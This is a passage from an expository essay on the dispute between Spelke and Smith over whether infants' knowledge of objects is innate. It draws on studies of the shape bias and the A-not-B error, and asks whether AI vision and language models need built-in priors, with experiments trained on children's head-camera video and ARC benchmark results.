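Booth and Waxman (2002) tested this by telling three-year-olds short stories about unfamiliar objects. Every child saw the same objects and heard the same new nouns. In one version the object had a mommy and daddy who loved it, and in the other an astronaut had made it for a job on a spaceship. Children who heard the astronaut story extended the name by shape alone, while those who heard about the parents also required a match in texture. When the experimenters put eyes on the objects but told the astronaut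 story, the children still treated them as artefacts. Booth and Waxman also cite an experiment in which four-year-olds saw an object taken out of a box that fitted it exactly. The children extended the object's name to similar objects but not to the box, although the box had the same shape.

Smith and three colleagues replied in 2003. According to *Bringing theories of word learning in line with the evidence* (Booth and Waxman, 2003), they denied ever claiming that perception alone explains word learning, said they had found the same effects themselves, and argued that the stories did not reveal the mechanism. The stories consist of words, and Smith's account had always allowed words to direct attention. Booth and Waxman called this "terminological sleight of hand", because Smith's earlier experiments had varied grammatical cues, such as whether a noun followed "a", whereas the stories told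 children what sort of thing the object was. They also pointed out that Smith and her co-authors had once described word learning as the work of a "dumb attentional mechanism" sealed off from general knowledge, a description that fails if knowledge about parents and spaceships can affect the mechanism.

Booth and Waxman have the stronger case about three-year-olds. A learned association between words like "mommy" and texture might produce the same result, but Smith's group would have to demonstrate it. The experiment is much less informative about 17-month-olds, who have not yet acquired the bias. Children could learn to attend to shape through simple associations and later use what they know about animals and artefacts. Waxman and the psychologist Susan Gelman would resist even this compromise, because they hold that from early on infants take words to refer to kinds of things and do not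 merely associate sounds with sights. Kucker and colleagues have since moved somewhat closer to their critics' view. They now describe the shape bias as a first guess about a new category, and agree that children later learn much more about cups than their shape.

### Things and the holes between them

Spelke's question of why children see things, and not the holes between them, is about an earlier point in the process. Smith's training study could not answer it, because the experimenter gave the children separate toys to play with.

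In a footnote to the study, Smith and colleagues allowed that their four steps might require a child who already perceives shape as a distinct property, which would make the perception of shape a prior constraint on learning. They left the question open because computer simulations had shown that a system could come to separate such properties by learning categories. But even a successful simulation of this kind would only explain how children tell shape from colour, and we would still need an explanation of how they tell objects from gaps.

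Kucker and colleagues answer more directly that handling an object separates it from its surroundings and helps the visual system learn its three-dimensional shape. This could plausibly explain how children come to perceive shape in detail. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, found that toddlers' recognition of objects changes before the shape bias appears. But handling comes too late to explain how infants first pick out objects, since four-month-olds already did so in the rod experiment.

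Spelke can therefore accept everything Smith found about the shape bias. Those findings show that one apparently built-in piece of knowledge is learned, but they are not direct evidence for or against the continuity principle.

### Reaching to the wrong place

Smith's work with Thelen concerns what infants know about hidden objects. It deals with the A-not-B error, a mistake that Piaget discovered. In the task, an experimenter hides a toy under a lid at location A, waits a few seconds and lets the infant reach for it. After several successful reaches to A, the experimenter hides the toy at location B while the infant watches. Infants of eight to ten months usually still reach to A, but by twelve months most search correctly. Piaget concluded that the younger infants do not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions.

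In *Cognition as a dynamic system*, Smith (2005) explains the error without assuming that infants lack a concept of an object. In the model she developed with Thelen and others, each possible direction of reach has a level of activation that rises and falls over time, and the infant reaches in the direction where activation is highest. The two lids constantly provide a little activation at both locations. Hiding the toy adds a strong but brief boost at one of them. Each reach also leaves a memory that adds activation at the same place on later trials. When the experimenter hides the toy at B, activation there is highest at first. It fades during the delay, until the accumulated memory of reaching to A makes activation higher at A and the infant reaches there.

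On this account, small changes to the task should remove the error, and several do. Infants search correctly if they can reach at once. How often they make the error also depends on how many times they have reached to A and how noticeable the lids are. More surprisingly, the account predicts that the memory of a reach should have less influence if the infant's body changes, because the memory includes how to move the arm from a particular position. Smith reports that infants who sat during the A trials and stood for the B trial searched correctly, even at eight months, though other distractions did not help. Adding or removing wrist weights between the A and B trials also removed the error.

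Researchers can also produce the error where Piaget would not have expected it. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, a review sympathetic to Smith, emphasises that infants make the error even when nothing is hidden. Forgetting that objects persist cannot explain why an infant reaches for the wrong one of two visible objects. The review also emphasises that experimenters have produced the error in two-year-olds by making the reaching task harder.

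A commentary on the model, *Looking closely at infants*, objected that these experiments use a task quite different from Piaget's, and that the model has "fatal flaws" and neglects the prefrontal cortex. The main rival explanation is that infants are still poor at two things the task requires: remembering where the toy is and suppressing a habit of reaching to A. This also explains the effect of delay. The explanation is now so widely accepted that, according to the review *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (2026), the task has become one of the most common measures of early self-control and working memory. The effects of posture and weight favour Smith and Thelen, though the rival view could also account for them if a habit is easier to suppress when the body feels different.

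Both explanations reject Piaget's, and this helps Spelke. If infants reach to the wrong place for reasons unrelated to their understanding of objects, the error is no evidence that they lack that understanding. Smith draws the more radical conclusion that the idea of an object concept adds nothing to the explanation. In her view, a plan to reach that stays active while the toy is out of sight already amounts to a "belief" that the toy is there. Some say that the infant has the concept but the task conceals it. Smith objects that no possible result could refute this claim.

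This warning about explaining away failures is fair, but Spelke's case rests on successes. Four-month-olds respond to the hidden part of a rod without reaching for it, so a plan to reach cannot explain their response. Smith's view does better at explaining conflicting results from different tasks. In *To have and to hold*, Perry (2015) notes that infants of three to four months look longer when a ball seems to have passed through a barrier, yet much older children fail to use a visible barrier to work out which door a ball is behind. Perry takes this as a reason to stop asking whether children simply have the knowledge.

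### What babies do and what they see

In her later work, Smith pays more attention to how infants' bodies and actions determine what they can learn from. Nine-month-olds, for example, often fail to get a toy out of a clear box with an opening at the side, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Smith and two colleagues gave eight-month-olds either clear or opaque buckets to play with at home, with no instructions to the parents. A month later, the infants who had played with clear buckets quickly found the opening in a clear box, and the others did not. The infants with clear buckets had learned to recognise transparent surfaces by sight by touching them.

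Actions also affect how children extend names to new objects. Perry describes an experiment in which Smith taught two-year-olds to move an object called a "wug" up and down. The children then extended the name to objects stretched vertically rather than horizontally. Children who had only watched the experimenter make the movement showed no such preference.

Very young babies can do little with their hands, but their position and posture still affect what they see. In *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants*, Anderson, Candy and colleagues (2024) used head-mounted cameras to record what infants and adults see at home. The recordings totalled 70 hours and came from ten infants and ten of their adult caregivers in Bloomington, according to Indiana University, where Smith works. The infants' views contained fewer edges than the adults', and the edges ran in fewer directions.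 The researchers used four measures of how simple and visible the edges in an image were. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the unique visual environments of infants* reports that 36 per cent of the infants' images scored high on at least three of these measures, compared with 7 per cent of the adults'.

Smith's group made similar recordings in a crowded fishing village in Chennai, India, where there is little electricity and people spend much of the day outdoors. At six and twelve months, infants there saw very different scenes from infants in Bloomington, but the youngest infants in both places saw much the same simple, high-contrast patterns. Smith suspects that babies turn towards such patterns and that parents learn to put their babies where they are content to look.

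It is less clear how much babies choose what they see. Petroff and colleagues (2025), in *The world through infant eyes*, found that horizontal and vertical lines already predominate in infants' views at three weeks, before infants can reliably hold themselves upright. In the laboratory study *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a scene did not affect how long the younger infants looked, though the older ones may have preferred more complex scenes. The recordings also do not show what the infants learned from what was in front of them, although Smith's group has found that AI vision systems learn better when trained on such images first.

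Smith has suggested an evolutionary reason for this pattern. Horses can run soon after birth, while human babies spend about three months doing little but looking and listening, and several more gaining control of their heads and posture. She thinks evolution may have favoured this slow start because it gives babies simple things to see first, which builds a better visual system. This is speculation. If it is right, the timing of motor development is an unlearned influence on what babies come to know, and Bates and her colleagues accepted timing as one kind of biological constraint.

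## Whether AI systems need built-in knowledge

Engineers face a practical version of this dispute when they decide how much to build into an AI system before training it. A prior, or inductive bias, is anything present before training that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others. Every learning system has priors, but researchers disagree about whether AI systems need priors about particular things, such as objects, or can learn about those things with a general method and enough data. AI systems are also useful in the dispute about infants, because researchers can find out exactly what a system started with and what data it was trained on, which they can't do with a baby.

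### The case for building it in

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that AI systems lack the "start-up software" that children have from early on. They focused on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Much of their account of intuitive physics came from Spelke, whose work they cited for the claim that infants of two months or younger expect objects to persist, hold together, follow continuous paths and not pass through one another.

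Lake and colleagues argued for giving machines something similar mostly because it would speed up learning. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People who had played for a few minutes did better than neural networks with almost a thousand hours of experience. Lake and colleagues suggested that a network would learn faster if it already treated the screen as a set of stable objects that obey physical rules. It might also cope with a change in the colour of the birds or fish without the retraining it would otherwise need.

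Lake and colleagues explicitly took no position on whether the start-up software is built in, learned beforehand, or some of each, although their proposal sounds like nativism. They adopted Spelke's account of what infants know and how early they know it, without adopting her claim that the knowledge is unlearned.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, borrowed from Spelke in much the same way. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) proposed a system that would learn from experience, "like a child", to deal with objects, agents and places. The paper sets out Spelke's theory of core knowledge and lists what infants can do at each age up to 18 months. Machines would be tested against this list, but they could learn the abilities on it rather than have them built in. DARPA's programme also helped to pay for research by Orhan and Lake, described below, which suggests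 that strong priors may be unnecessary.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does argue for innateness as such. DeepMind had announced that its Go-playing programs reached superhuman strength from a blank slate, without human examples. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) called such claims overstated and argued that AI researchers should pay more attention to innateness. The programs learned without human games, but their designers had given them the rules and a method of searching through possible moves.

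Marcus takes from Spelke the idea that innate knowledge helps children learn. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he adds that at least one learning mechanism must be innate. Spelke had made a similar argument against Smith about contiguity. This is correct, but it gives engineers very little guidance, because every AI system has a learning rule that it did not learn. Marcus also says that a nativist need not believe in innate knowledge of any particular domain. By that definition, Bates was a nativist and Smith probably is too.

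### What Smith says about AI

Smith's comments on AI are mostly about data. In her 2018 award address, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?*, she compared the shape bias with what engineers call one-shot learning. A two-year-old who watches a tractor at work and hears its name will probably then recognise other kinds of tractor, and will not mistake a backhoe for one. Children learn to do this, and Smith was confident that machines could too if researchers trained them on images from infants' head cameras.

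At a 2022 Santa Fe Institute workshop, summarised in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), someone asked Smith what would happen if AI systems received the data that infants' behaviour produces. She replied that researchers had tried this and that it helped, but that a system that learns from a baby's recordings still differs from a baby, who keeps producing new data by acting. She also suggested training language models on the way parents talk to children, to get a better idea of what a learner can pick up from language alone.

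The following year Smith spoke at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), she described three principles of infant learning: learners control their own input, the order of the input matters, and the input comes in connected episodes. One such episode is a meal. Parents seldom name most of the objects on the table, but during one meal they may say "pizza" several times while the pizza is in view. Smith thinks a single episode like this can teach a child the word permanently.

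Her most direct statements come from the Santa Fe Institute podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, where she called data the "biggest fail point" of current AI. She said evolution has curated the data that children learn from, while AI companies scrape theirs off the web. When co-host Melanie Mitchell asked whether something more fundamental was missing, Smith didn't think so. She wanted better data, which would come through several senses and directly from the world rather than through other people's interpretations of it. She added that acting is important as well as observing, because what a learner already knows affects what it does next, and therefore what it sees.

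Smith does not say in any of these remarks that AI can do without built-in knowledge, and the objection in her 1999 article doesn't transfer well to machines. She complained that calling an infant's knowledge innate leaves its origin unexplained. If an engineer writes a physics simulator into a program, we know where it came from. The remaining questions are whether the simulator helps and whether the program could have learned the same things without it. Smith's remarks do commit her to the testable claim that the source and order of the training data should make a large difference.

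### Learning from children's recordings

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, proposed testing how much general-purpose networks could learn from what a child sees. Orhan and Lake (2023) extended this work in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, training separate networks, without labels, on head-camera video from each of three children. The video totalled 472 hours, recorded for an hour or two a week when the children were between about 6 and 31 months old. The researchers then froze the networks and tested how useful their output was for nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places.

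On average, a network trained on recordings from one child scored 65 to 70 per cent as well as the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, while an untrained network scored 19 per cent as well. Orhan and Lake cautiously suggested that an innate ability to pick out objects may therefore be unnecessary. They were cautious because their networks separated objects from backgrounds less cleanly than the ImageNet network did. The recordings covered only about 40 days of waking experience, and more might have helped.

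The results give less support to Smith's view that the source of the data matters. Networks trained on 200 hours of head-camera video from adults did about as well as those trained on video from two of the three children (66 per cent). Networks trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips did better than those trained on any child's video (75 per cent). Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist, has also found children's recordings harder for models to learn from. A child's home videos may show only one dog, and a model trained on them fails to recognise other dogs. Frank thought children might do better than models because they have bodies, because other people teach them, or because they have some built-in concepts of objects and agents.

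Frank and his colleagues have since had much more success by changing the learning task. The network in Aw, Kotar and colleagues' *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) receives one frame of a video, plus a tenth of another frame from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the few pieces of the second mainly help the network work out what has moved. To find an object, the researchers shift a small patch of an image and check which other parts the network predicts will move with it.

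The network learned from 868 hours of video, roughly three months of waking experience, collected from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Given two views of a scene, it judged which of two points was farther away with over 90 per cent accuracy. It marked out objects about as well as several systems trained on large sets of human-labelled images. It scored almost perfectly on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or supports things. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child performed similarly on most tasks.

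This is a strong result for learning. In the rod experiment, Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds also used common motion to decide what belonged together. The network learned from video which parts of a scene tend to move together, but the researchers supplied the rule that such parts make up one object.

Progress on word learning is less certain. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model learned to link words with objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings, but notes that it is still unclear how robust this learning is.

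### The order of experience

Smith and Justin Wood, who led the chick experiments, helped run the most direct test of her claim about order. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues used recordings from infants aged 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months, with about 40 hours from nine or ten infants in each group. They trained networks in three equal stages, either from youngest to oldest or from oldest to youngest, and compared them with networks trained on a random mixture. They then tested how well the networks' output could be used to classify new videos, for example by the action someone was performing or the way a toy was moving.

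The natural order gave the best results and the reverse order the worst, although both groups of networks received the same recordings. The advantage seems to come from the simple, slowly changing scenes in front of the youngest infants. When the researchers trained the networks on single frames, or chose frames with similar numbers of edges, the gap between the two orders largely closed. The effect was smaller in two other kinds of network. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, from another group, also reports better object recognition and depth perception when training begins with infant-like input.

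However, Sheybani and colleagues found that order mattered less the longer they trained the networks. Makers of large AI systems train for far longer, so it is uncertain how much they would gain. Aw and colleagues also trained a network on one child's recordings in order of age, in a single pass, and it did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. This is only weak evidence against Smith, because the benefit in her own study came mainly from the first few months, and their recordings of this child began at nine months. Orhan and Lake's recordings also missed those early months.

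### Hidden objects

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network predicts that hidden objects will persist, which none of the experiments above did. The model, Meta's V-JEPA, learns by predicting the covered parts of a video in terms of features it has learned, not individual pixels. The researchers adapted the looking-time method by showing the model pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measuring how far each departed from the model's predictions. They counted the model as correct if its error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

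V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on one set of videos, 66 per cent on a second and 62 per cent on a third, while untrained networks were close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of instructional videos scored over 70 per cent on each property in the first set, though it repeated those videos until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

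V-JEPA's detailed results bear on Spelke's argument that if infants learned from experience, they should do better on inertia than on continuity. The second set of videos tested both. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 65 per cent on continuity and 62 per cent on inertia, against about 55 and 54 per cent for untrained networks. The comparison is rough because the items may have differed in difficulty. Still, the model learned from video and showed no advantage on inertia, which makes Spelke's inference look weaker.

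The model was no better than an untrained network at detecting when one solid object passed through another, although infants did respond to this in Baillargeon's experiment with the truck.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on the same children's recordings that Orhan and Lake had used. They used a harder test, with videos that had changing shadows and, in some cases, a moving camera, and got much worse results.

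| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, trained by Su and colleagues | 472 hours from three children | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| Model from Orhan's group | Children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA, trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

The third model came from *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (Orhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that it learned to recognise actions well from a few examples. The fourth is the one that had scored over 70 per cent on the easier videos. So whatever these models learned about hidden objects in 2025 did not carry over well to more realistic scenes.

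This gives nativists little support, since the failure of a few learning methods does not show that every method would fail. Su and colleagues suggest that models may need new architectures, or data about the learner's own movements as well as video. The second suggestion is close to what Smith says about acting.

### What the designers built in

The table applies Bates's distinction between architecture, timing and representations to the four main studies.

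| Study | Architecture | Timing | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Lake | General image networks that learn to match altered views of the same frame | None | None |
| Sheybani and colleagues | General networks, mainly one that fills in hidden parts of a video | Stages ordered by the infants' age | None |
| Garrido and colleagues | A network that predicts hidden parts of a video in terms of learned features | None | None |
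| Aw and colleagues | A network that predicts a frame from an earlier one and a few pieces, plus fixed procedures for extracting motion, depth and objects | None in the main version | None, unless the procedures count |

All four networks had to learn their connections, so they support Bates's view that a system can acquire a good deal of knowledge without innate representations. But the architecture column includes some built-in assumptions about objects. Orhan and Lake trained their networks partly on cropped and recoloured copies of the same frame, which in effect builds in the assumption that a change of colour or position does not change what a thing is.

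Aw and colleagues call their model a form of "architectural nativism", in which a small scaffold is innate and the content is learned. They suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain, and they see their results as a challenge to nativists who believe in extensive innate concepts. But a procedure that treats whatever moves together as one object is very close to Spelke's principle that objects hold together. The scaffold also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced either the training task or the procedures with more ordinary ones, performance fell on all three tasks they compared.

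### Puzzles that assume core knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet used the idea of core knowledge to design a test called ARC. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume some familiarity with objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, a list Chollet based on Spelke's work. Chollet wanted to compare how well people and machines handle new problems using only background knowledge that all people share.

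AI systems at first scored very low on later versions of the test. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version. The third, ARC-AGI-3, tests reasoning in interactive environments. The best models scored under 1 per cent on it when it came out, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes much higher scores from ARC Prize for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

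For engineers, this is good evidence that a system can solve problems that call on core knowledge without the kind of early experience infants have. It is much weaker evidence about infants, partly because these systems need so much training. Frank estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from 500 billion and recent models from over 10 trillion. Frank thinks such models have refuted the old formal arguments that nobody could learn grammar from examples. But children probably don't learn the way these models do, because the models need thousands of times more language than a child ever hears.

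Brains may also learn differently from deep networks. Orhan and Lake point out that the standard way of training these networks is biologically implausible. If brains have to use less powerful methods, infants may need more innate help than networks do.

The training data also comes from people who already understand objects. Writers describe cups and doors as things that stay put, and someone filming a cooking lesson keeps the pan in view. A model can learn a great deal from this that a newborn would have to get some other way. Recordings from children's head cameras only partly solve this problem, because the children could already pick out objects and turn towards them, and could soon hold them up to look at.
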